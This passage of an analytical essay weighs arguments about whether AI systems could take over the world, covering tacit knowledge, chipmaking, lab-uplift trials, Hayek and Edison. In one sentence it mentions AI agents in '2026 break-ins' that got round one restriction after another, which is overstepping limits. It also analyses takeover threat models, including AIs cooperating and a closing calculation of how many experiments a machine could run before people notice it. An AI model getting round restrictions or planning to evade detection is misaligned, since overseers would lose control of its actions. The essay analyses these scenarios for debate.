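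The comparison is weaker than it looks, because well-established physical laws imply that perpetual motion is impossible, but no comparable law implies that mathematics will never be able to model complex systems. As for Feynman and Heisenberg, Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

Experts can be wrong about what is mathematically impossible. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. One assumption concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had supposed that the work must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, an exponent of 2, and the new method lowers the exponent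 to 1.9992. The improvement is tiny and has no bearing on brains, but it breaks a limit that many specialists had treated as fixed.

Landgrebe and Smith gave their fullest answer in the 2026 essay, where they respond to the principle, associated with the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, and so presumably a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that it would help only someone who already had the right equations and starting conditions. For one brain, that would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

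This is an excellent reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and say they don't claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if its dynamics were known, so the obstacle is of a different kind from the halting problem. They think it is permanent because the human mind can't create mathematics able to model complex systems as wholes, even with the help of optimisation algorithms. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future mathematicians, and they have not proved it.

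Simon is also unsure that good approximations are as scarce as the argument requires. Nobody has an exact general solution for three or more bodies moving under one another's gravity, but NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres across, 7 million miles away, and changed its path. Simon admits in a longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), that the weather is harder to model, and that even NASA can't forecast it a month ahead. How accurate a model must be depends on what it is used for.

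### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever emulate a human brain, people might still be able to build a machine that does what a brain does.

Rapaport separates the two by distinguishing emulation from simulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same results by any method. It emulates the other if it also produces them in the same way, perhaps down to the internal steps. Two librarians can both put a shelf of books in alphabetical order, one by inserting each book in its place and the other by sorting piles and merging them. Neither needs to know how the other did it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

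The evidence on emulation favours Landgrebe and Smith. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer gives the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped all the connections between them but still can't model the worm's behaviour, so emulating a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is unlikely to be easy. But the same reviewer notes that a brain does much besides produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of it a machine would need to reproduce to get the intelligence alone.

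Simon reaches a similar conclusion by comparison with hurricanes. No model can predict exactly when and where a particular storm now at sea will come ashore, but meteorologists can build models that generate realistic storms, which behave as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, even if nobody could build a copy of a particular person that would make all the same choices, somebody might build a new system with human-level intelligence. Being unable to copy a person would therefore be a serious obstacle for anyone hoping to live forever as software, but it would give little reason to stop worrying about a takeover.

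In the longer paper, Simon adds a comparison with 1980s drum machines. The SP-1200 couldn't reproduce the small irregularities in a human drummer's timing, but hip-hop producers still made music with it. Their records are evidence against the claim that only a perfect copy of a drummer could make music.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied to Rapaport that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They think mathematics can't model even a parrot that masters an unfamiliar situation at the first attempt while foraging. They have a point, since their book defines an adequate model as one good enough for the task, and Rapaport sometimes writes as though they demanded a flawless one. But their argument still has a gap, because a machine that succeeds at a task meets that standard whether or not anyone has a model of the parrot.

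Landgrebe and Smith also insist that anything engineers build must be a logic system, because engineering requires a model that predicts how the product will behave. Saba disagrees, because an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself as it runs, even though no general method can predict what that program will do. Modern AI models support his point, since their developers choose a training method and a great deal of data, and often discover only afterwards what the result can do. The trained network is in one sense a mathematical model, as Landgrebe and Smith can argue, but nobody had to work out a model of the brain before building it.

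### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Arguments over what machines could match long relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Landgrebe and Smith make a strong case against these. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign that the answers had leaked into the training data. Bad tests make a high score poor evidence of an ability, but, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, they don't show that the ability is absent.

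An unsolved problem in mathematics is a better test, because no training data can contain an answer that nobody has found. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

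In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The Jacobian counterexample is therefore clearer evidence of originality, but few people alive can do the kind of work behind either result.

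Nobody built these systems by modelling a mathematician's brain, so they are direct evidence against the claim that a machine must emulate the brain to match human ability, at least in mathematics, one of the most demanding things people do. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's expectation that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Their essay, which appeared after both results, deals with benchmarks and doesn't discuss either result.

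They could answer as they did when DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. They called that a stunning achievement, but one confined to a closed world with complete rules. Mathematics is far more open than Go, since the solver has no list of legal moves that is sure to contain a good idea. But it helps that a machine can check whether it has succeeded in mathematics, as it can in Go. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line.

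No such check exists for winning a stranger's trust or holding a nervous coalition together. The people involved also respond to what the machine does, so the situation changes as it acts. A proof about fluid equations doesn't help anyone forecast a turbulent river either, and turbulence is one of the book's main examples of what mathematics can't master. The results of 2026 refute a general rule that only a copy of a brain can do a brain's work. They don't show which other parts of that work machines can do, and they provide no evidence about social skill or will.

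### Would a takeover need every human ability?

A machine that never reached general human intelligence might still match or beat people at whatever it takes to gain control. Fjelland accepts the whole case against general machine intelligence but rejects the claim in the book's title. He questions whether ruling the world requires general intelligence, and remarks that the politicians of the last decade give some reason to doubt it.

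Landgrebe and Smith do argue for the connection. In the first edition, they consider the "Singularity", a point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. To bring it about, a machine would have to engineer another machine more intelligent than itself. At least in the early stages, it would need help from people, so it would have to persuade them to join a series of highly complex projects. Only a machine with general human-level intelligence could do that, they say, and no such machine is possible.

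Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine would need people at first. Karnofsky's AIs also depend on human allies to rent their buildings. But it doesn't follow that a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to persuade some people to help. A swindler can talk a bank clerk into a transfer while being bad at raising children, telling jokes or consoling a friend. Machines could also pay people to cover for some weaknesses, as Bostrom's AI does, or use different systems for different jobs. Landgrebe and Smith would therefore have to show that machines will always lack an ability that a takeover requires, not just that they will always lack some human ability.

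Landgrebe and Smith's best candidate for something machines can't have is a will. Simon suggests that artificial systems might outperform people at many tasks involved in seeking power, much as people outperform chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith answer that seeking power requires a will, and that a computer can't have one.

If having a will means consciously wanting something, a machine could do without one, just as a chess program can win without wanting to. If it means persisting towards an aim despite obstacles, machines already have a modest amount. The OpenAI agents behind the 2026 break-ins got round one restriction after another to finish their tasks. It is harder to say whether such persistence could sustain a plan for years while events keep disrupting it, and that depends more on judgement than on will.

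Fjelland worries about people who stop practising their skills because a machine has taken over the work, though he doesn't expect robots to seize power. In 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its satellite antenna failed. The automatic navigation kept giving plausible but wrong positions. The crew trusted it for about thirty hours, and an officer failed to report that he hadn't seen an important buoy. The ship ran aground on a sandbar. This was a small-scale passive loss of control, involving equipment with no general intelligence or will.

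Landgrebe and Smith's most promising point may be a narrower one about practical intelligence, on which their second edition includes new material. They describe this intelligence as operating below consciousness and dominating most of what people do, and they maintain that machines can't acquire it because no relevant training data could ever exist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins based their own doubts about AI on this kind of know-how. Landgrebe and Smith's claim can be tested by watching what machines learn to do, unlike a claim about all possible mathematics.

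## Can a machine learn what nobody has written down?

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no training data could exist for practical intelligence is a recent version of an older argument. People cannot explain how they do most of the things they do well, and on the traditional view a computer can do only what somebody has explained to it. If both statements were true, machines that tried to take control could do only what was in the manuals, which would exclude much of the work of running a port, a power station or an army.

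### Skill without rules

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Someone who knows that a bicycle turns when its rider leans may still fall off, while a good rider may know no mechanics. Ryle denied that the good rider must be applying a theory without noticing it. He argued that if every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, no one could ever begin to act, because choosing and applying a rule can also be done well or badly and would therefore require further rules.

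Ryle's regress is a good argument about people, but it doesn't count against machines. A processor executes an instruction without first working out how, so the regress never starts. The case against machines also requires that nobody could write the instructions.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term "tacit knowledge", gave a reason to believe this. The philosopher Charles Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains it with a portrait of the American campaigner Ida B. Wells, which an artist assembled from photographs of women important to the suffrage movement. A viewer sees Wells when looking at the whole portrait, but sees only the other women when looking at the photographs one at a time. Polanyi thought that skills work the same way. A pianist relies on the feel of her fingers while she attends to the music, and she is likely to stumble if she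 attends to her fingers instead. Trying to list the clues behind a skill changes how a person uses them, so the list always leaves something out.

Dreyfus used this line of thought to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He later described five stages of skill, from the novice who follows an instructor's rules to the expert who sees what a situation calls for and acts. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave him, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and may not notice doing it. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code, but if Dreyfus was right, those answers were rules the specialists had stopped using.

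*From judgment to calculation* (Gill, 2019) reports the sociologist Massimo Negrotti's objection that the five stages describe intuition but don't explain it. He argues that an expert's brain may still be applying rules, very quickly and unconsciously, and that nobody becomes an expert without having learned the rules. That second claim is doubtful for walking or a first language, which children pick up before anyone could explain a rule to them. Even if experts were applying rules unconsciously, the programmers could have made little use of those rules, because the experts couldn't report them.

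### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins spent 45 years studying the physicists who detect gravitational waves. He thinks earlier writers treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain but don't, either because they are keeping it secret or because nobody has thought to ask. A technician may let a certain pump warm up for ten minutes without ever having mentioned it, and her apprentice learns to do the same by watching her. A machine that learned only from documents would miss it. Collins doesn't regard this as a permanent barrier, since somebody could ask the technician.

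Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Dreyfus thought computers could not acquire skills of this sort because no set of explicit instructions could capture them. Collins disagrees. As Lowney explains, Collins regards the body as a kind of machine, so other machines could in principle do what it does. If a robot can ride a bicycle, engineers can take it apart and explain how its parts enable it to ride.

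Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins thought machines couldn't have it. The economics blog Knowledge Problem presented the argument in 2010, the year Collins published *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, using the example of cycling through a busy city. Besides balancing, a cyclist has to understand the unspoken conventions of traffic, which differ between places and change over time, and which the blog called "unknowable to any entity but humans". People in Naples and Oslo would differ on how long a driver may hesitate before others take it as giving way, and most of them couldn't put the rule into words. On Collins's account, a person keeps up with such conventions by living among the people who have them, which a machine doesn't do.

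*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes that societies hold knowledge in this sense. It argues that Collins confuses the collective with the merely social, because his evidence shows only that people interact. If this is correct, each driver has simply formed habits by dealing with other drivers, and it is harder to see why a machine that dealt with enough drivers couldn't form suitable habits too.

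### Driving as a test

Driving in a city takes all three kinds of knowledge. According to Lowney, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can write down as explicit instructions. Collins argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes social knowledge that no algorithm can contain.

Cars now do this without a driver. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who is scathing about much of the robot industry, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that people have come to expect robotaxis to drive in cities as well as humans do, with nobody on board to take over. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, agrees that the technology of Waymo, a sister company of Google, basically works. He said so in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya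 Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used. Lee still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless.

Getting there was slow. By Lee's account, Waymo's software was handling about 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years earlier, but predicting when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard. A car that meets a hundred tricky situations on each trip would make about one mistake per trip at the lower rate and one mistake in a hundred trips at the higher. Most of the difficulty was in the rare cases, roughly where Dreyfus and Collins would have expected it, but they had predicted that machines would fail, not just that they would take a long time to succeed.

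Lowney doesn't think either of them was really wrong. He thinks they had noticed genuine differences between kinds of skill, but mistakenly treated each difference as a limit on what machines could do, and so had to revise their claims whenever a machine exceeded it. He prefers Polanyi's position that a skill can remain impossible to reduce to rules even after a machine has acquired it. That may be the better philosophy of mind, but it gives no reason to worry less about a takeover, because a machine that could run a port would be just as useful to the other machines whether or not anyone could reduce its skill to rules.

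Collins responds to this kind of setback in his 2024 paper *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, using the example of chess. Dreyfus had predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Collins says Dreyfus "was not as wrong as it appears", because he was reasoning from what people then knew about chess programs. The programs compared possible moves and countermoves, whose number grows rapidly with each step ahead, and everyone was surprised that looking only a little further ahead was enough to win nearly every time. Collins adds that his own earlier criticisms concerned programs built from hand-written rules. He says neural networks are a different target for criticism because they learn much more like people growing up in a society.

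The same defence would also apply to driving. It is reasonable as an account of the history, but it means that "never" meant something like "not by any method we know of". Rapaport found the same weakness in Landgrebe and Smith's survey of mathematical models.

### How a network learns without being told

Suppose a program has to learn how hard to brake. It multiplies the car's speed by a number called a weight, and brakes with the resulting force. The weight starts at 0.1, so at a speed of 10 the program brakes with a force of 1. A human driver at that speed brakes with a force of 4, which means the program's error is 3. The training procedure corrects the weight with a simple formula:

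new weight = old weight + 0.005 × error × speed

The first correction raises the weight to 0.25, which gives a force of 2.5. The next two raise it to 0.325 and 0.3625. Each correction halves the error, and the weight settles at 0.4. Nobody gave the program that number, and the driver could not have, because she brakes by feel.

With a single weight, anyone can read off the rule, which is to brake with a force of 0.4 times the speed. A modern network has billions of weights arranged in layers, each feeding its output to the next. A method called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all a little. After enough examples the network may perform very well, but its developers usually can't say what rule it is following, if it is following one.

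People don't always have to give a machine the right answers separately. Collins gives the example of a network that sorts badly handwritten digits into the correct ten groups with almost no guidance, which it can do because the people who wrote the digits put the pattern there. He calls this "implicit supervision", and it also explains how a language model can learn from ordinary text. Anyone who has typed "What is the highest mountain in t" will almost certainly continue with "he world", so the text itself contains the right answer for what comes next.

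This refutes the argument that machines can't have a skill because nobody can state its rules. Lowney goes further and likens neural networks to what Polanyi described. In his view, the inputs combine into a result that none of them carries alone, and what the layers in between do is hard to put into words. He compares training to martial arts, where a student may try for months to follow an instructor's advice before his body learns to put the power of his hips into a punch. Lowney notes that Polanyi himself underestimated the early theory of neural networks.

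But a network does need examples, or at least some way to score its attempts. Driving provides plenty of both, since cameras and other sensors record the road, human drivers demonstrate what to do, and a collision is easy to recognise. A network has much less to learn from when nobody records what a skilled person is responding to, or when nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Having a usable record of a skill therefore now matters more than being able to put it into words.

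### What experts only say to each other

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that much of what specialists know is never written down. In their main example, Collins sent a small group of physicists he studied a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They all ignored it, although one conceded that "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

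Their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author. The journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the paper looked like typical anti-relativity work, which physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins adds that their training had taught them which journals to read and which assumptions to accept. They had learned most of this through years of talk within a small circle. A language model trained on published writing has little access to that talk, and in print a fringe paper can look much like a sound one.

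Collins and Thorne also tested models on puzzles. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. About a year later, language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people writing about the failure or correcting it by hand, not to better reasoning. When they invented a new variant, a panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different answers. Collins and Thorne expect the models to catch up on that one too, after people write about it or correct it.

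This explanation may be right for a well-known puzzle, but it can't explain the Jacobian counterexample, which was new. The argument about conversation is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well models reason. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but a newcomer deciding which of forty engineering reports to trust will struggle without gossip about their authors. Machines that had just taken over an industry would be in the newcomer's position.

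Even so, Collins and Thorne are describing a lack of access. A company that records its meetings, calls and messages, as some might for ordinary reasons, gives a model much of what an apprentice would overhear. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that unforeseeable developments could undermine their arguments. Collins, who has argued for decades that machines lack social knowledge, had already allowed that language models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire an equivalent of a child's early upbringing.

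### If the chip workers vanished

In his debate with Cotra, Lee discusses the semiconductor industry, which AI can't do without. He imagines that everyone who works in the industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks, and he thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to get the factories going again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, such as a machine that develops a particular fault without the right settings, and the textbooks don't contain those settings.

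Small details matter so much because chipmaking has so many steps. If a chip went through 500 steps and each succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of chips would work. If slightly wrong settings lowered each step's success rate to 99 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent would work. A new crew with a nearly perfect understanding of the process could therefore still make very few working chips.

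Cotra makes two replies. The first is that companies would have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese workers' knowledge before the workers disappeared, because automating their work is profitable. Lee isn't sure that it is. A factory would save some wages but might not run any faster, and he suspects that most of the routine work is already automated and that the remaining people are there to deal with breakdowns. The magazine's interviewer, Clara Collier, objects that attempts to build chip factories in America keep running into a shortage of people with the right training, and Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he wonders whether the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to write down and so might also be hard to automate.

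The profit motive is probably strong enough for chip factories. Collier points out that it weakens further up the supply chain, because a factory depends on thousands of components and materials, and training an AI on the quirks of one obscure supplier may never be worth the cost. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one very broad body of training material, and she thinks robots could learn physical work in the same way.

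Cotra's other reply is that AI systems may learn well enough to do without the workers. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. But Lee's thought experiment includes billions of intelligent people with the same textbooks and the same freedom to experiment, and he still thinks they might need decades. For this reply to work, the machines would have to learn much more from each trial than people do, or run many more trials. Game-playing programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves in a day or two, but a chip factory can't run that many trials because each one uses real materials and takes as long as the equipment needs to run.

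Lee admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view, so "decades" is only a guess. The two sides disagree about how much of the knowledge machines will have learned by the time they need it, though neither describes anything a machine could never learn. The answer depends largely on whether people have spent the intervening years teaching the machines. Knowledge scattered among so many people, the subject of the economist Friedrich Hayek's best-known work, also raises a question of cost.

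### The sense of touch

Bodily skill has proved harder for machines than Collins's theory suggests. Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that the humanoid robots then on offer would not learn to use their hands well, however much their makers spent on training them.

His evidence starts with human fingers. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. The laboratory then numbed her fingertips and asked her to do it again. She repeatedly failed to pick a match out of the box, gave up on one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled to turn the match she finally got hold of. The task took her four times as long. She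 still lit the match, using her eyes and whatever she could feel in the rest of her hand, so fine touch in the fingertips helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary.

Brooks thinks machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already had ways to capture them, store them and play them back to people elsewhere. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch. Figure and Tesla, two prominent makers of humanoid robots, were planning to train their machines on videos of people doing chores. Videos show where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel.

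Some robots learn from a person who steers them through a task by remote control. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that this method gives a precision of one to three centimetres, with little control of individual fingers and no sense of touch. That is enough for folding towels. Holson has also proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand or hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Brooks expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

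Cotra is more hopeful. She notes that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and agrees that they aren't very useful yet. She suspects their brains limit them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Lee agrees with Brooks about hands. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier suggests that a robot hand might solve this problem by combining pressure sensors with infrared, just as engineers added radar and laser sensors to cars because cameras can't do everything a human eye can.

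A humanoid that completed Holson's fifteen tasks in an unfamiliar house would be much better evidence against Brooks than production figures, which don't show what the robots can do with their hands. Brooks argues that robots lack data about touch, but people can start collecting it. He describes an MIT project in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand. The robot's fingers move with the person's, and the system records the readings from the robot's touch sensors.

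Machines also don't always need human hands. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks mentions that the soft packaging used for home deliveries has developed alongside the suction cups that pick it up. Companies changed the parcels rather than wait for a robot that could handle any parcel. Machines that had years to rearrange a warehouse could similarly do without much tacit knowledge. That would be harder in a hundred-year-old power station that they had to keep running from the first day.

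### Novices in a laboratory

An AI that couldn't do skilled physical work itself could have a person do it. How far that would get it depends partly on how much an untrained person can do on a machine's advice, which biologists have tested directly. The advice looked excellent when tested with questions alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

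*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work by 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

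Three of the tasks formed the core of the trial. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

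When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a very large benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none. It was less able to detect a benefit than planned because so few people completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

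Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if a novice has to see what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The people with AI also lost some confidence in it over the eight weeks, while those without it came to believe more strongly that it would have helped. But growing cells was supposed to be a classic example of a skill learned from a teacher, and more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Some of the knowledge that specialists had regarded as tacit was apparently online already.

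A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts more doubt on the explanation. It re-examined one of the tasks using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The task began with a choice of materials, which required no manual skill. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main problem. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the AI group had ended up with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

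Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implied. Good advice would probably have a smaller effect than that comparison suggests, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, a good part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and expect a new trial could show a larger benefit.

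## What does it cost to learn from the world?

Better advice can only pass on what somebody already knows. Machines trying to take control would also need facts scattered among thousands of people, such as which warehouse has a spare transformer this week, and facts nobody knows yet, such as whether a new weapon works. Gathering the scattered facts and discovering the unknown ones by experiment would take time and money. It could also expose the machines, because people might notice their questions or experiments.

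### Knowledge that nobody holds as a whole

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of scattered knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the data needed to run an economy never exist in one place, against economists who thought a government board could collect them and calculate the best use of resources. A panel of experts might hold all the scientific knowledge, but a great deal also depends on knowledge of what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns his living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of short-lived opportunities. Other people benefit from such knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision himself or cooperates with whoever does.

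Hayek didn't think that sending reports to the centre would solve the problem. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, which may matter for the decision. The facts also keep changing. Even a highly mechanised factory stays open because people make new arrangements every day, such as finding another supplier when one fails to deliver. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide, using prices to learn most of what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere use less tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

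Dispersed knowledge is not, in principle, a barrier to machines running the world. Machines that tried to do so from one data centre would be in the position of Hayek's planning board, but his argument is against centralisation, and machines could fill the role of his "man on the spot". If hundreds of millions of instances can run at once, each could look after one warehouse or one street, and they could use prices to trade with one another. Hayek also allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market.

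Some of the knowledge in Hayek's 1945 examples is now easier to collect. A computer can read a million individual bookings without averaging them into statistics, so a machine with access to the shipping companies' records could find the half-empty steamer. It couldn't read what nobody had entered, such as a dispatcher's suspicion that a customer is about to go bankrupt. As long as markets work, machines that need tin can buy it without knowing anything about mines. They would lose that option if their bid for power frightened people out of trading.

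### Will the knowledge stay divided?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applies Hayek's argument to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. In chess, he writes, more computing power lets a program look further ahead because the rules are simple and both players can see the whole board. Lee thinks most important work is different. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding by reading 180 more, because they mostly repeat what she knows.

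Computing power can move from one job to another, but knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies to have the best AI for chips. He also expects armies and weapons makers to keep what they know from a rogue AI that wants to build a robot army. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but he denies that a single system would master so many tasks, so quickly, that it could take over. He predicts a competitive economy with many AIs, none of them dominant.

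Specialised knowledge has proved easier to transfer than this suggests, at least in some fields. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic wrote the working knowledge of a protein-design project into about 16,000 words of instructions. Only about a third was scientific guidance, and the rest covered matters such as budgeting and delegation. With those instructions and free public software, general-purpose Claude models did a specialist's job on 16 proteins. But protein designers publish their methods, software and much of their data. Lee's argument is stronger for chipmakers and armies, which don't publish theirs, although a machine might steal their knowledge or receive it from a company that wanted help with its work.

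Even if the knowledge stayed divided among specialised AIs, Lee's conclusion would follow only if those AIs did not work together. If a rocket AI, a chip AI and a weapons AI cooperated, no single system would need to know everything.

### Edison's filaments

Lee also argues that intelligence can't replace trial and error. Armies find out that their assumptions were wrong when the battle starts, and companies find out whether customers want a product by trying to sell it. His main example is Thomas Edison, who by Lee's account tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Edison said that genius was one per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and Lee expects this hard work to require a lot of human help.

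The real search involved more inspiration than the saying implies. The Thomas A. Edison Papers, an archive at Rutgers University, show that Edison worked out early that he wanted a filament with high resistance and little surface to radiate heat. He concentrated on platinum until its price became a serious problem. By then his staff had built better vacuum pumps, which made it worth going back to carbon, which was much cheaper. On 22 October 1879 they tried a carbonised cotton thread, and the lamp burned for thirteen and a half hours before they turned up the current. Within a week they had carbonised twenty other materials, including cork, coconut hair and fishing line. By mid-November they had a lamp made with charred cardboard that was cheap and bright enough for their purposes.

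Good ideas saved Edison from testing at random, but he still had to keep testing for a long time after that. A laboratory notebook from July 1880, also in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, lists experimental lamps numbered 1259 and 1260, one with a paper filament and the other with bamboo from a fan. Nobody seems sure how many materials he tried in all, though Time magazine gives a figure of more than 6,000.

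Edison's tests weren't always reliable, either. The National Park Service's *Beehives of Invention*, a handbook on his laboratories, reports that cotton thread disappointed him when he first tried it, but he saw promise in it and marked it "T.A." in his notebook, for "Try Again".

### How long, how much and how visible

Suppose Edison had 1,600 materials to test and tested one a day. He would need more than four years. If better guesses cut the list to 160, he would need 160 days, and if he also tested on sixteen benches at once, he would need ten.

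Now suppose that each test lasts ninety days, because a lamp has to burn that long to pass. Sixteen benches would need ten rounds, or 900 days, to test 160 materials. With a bench for every material, testing them all would still take ninety days. A more intelligent Edison couldn't finish sooner unless he could do without a full test.

When the tests don't depend on one another, the relation is:

total time = time per test × (number of tests ÷ number of benches)

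The division is rounded up because a partly filled round takes as long as a full one. But the result of one test often determines what to try next. If the search needs five rounds in sequence and each test takes ninety days, the search will take at least 450 days, even with unlimited benches.

Intelligence can also shorten the test itself. Edison could have run his lamps hotter than normal so that they failed sooner. But he would first have had to run other tests to learn how the life of an overheated lamp relates to the life of a normal one.

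Extra benches save time, but they don't reduce the number of tests, which determines most of the expense and the risk of being noticed. Suppose each test has one chance in a thousand of making somebody suspicious. A machine that ran 160 tests would have about an 85 per cent chance of going unnoticed. With 1,600 tests the chance would fall to about 20 per cent, whether the machine ran them over four years or in a few months. To become harder to catch, machines would have to make better guesses so that they needed fewer tests.

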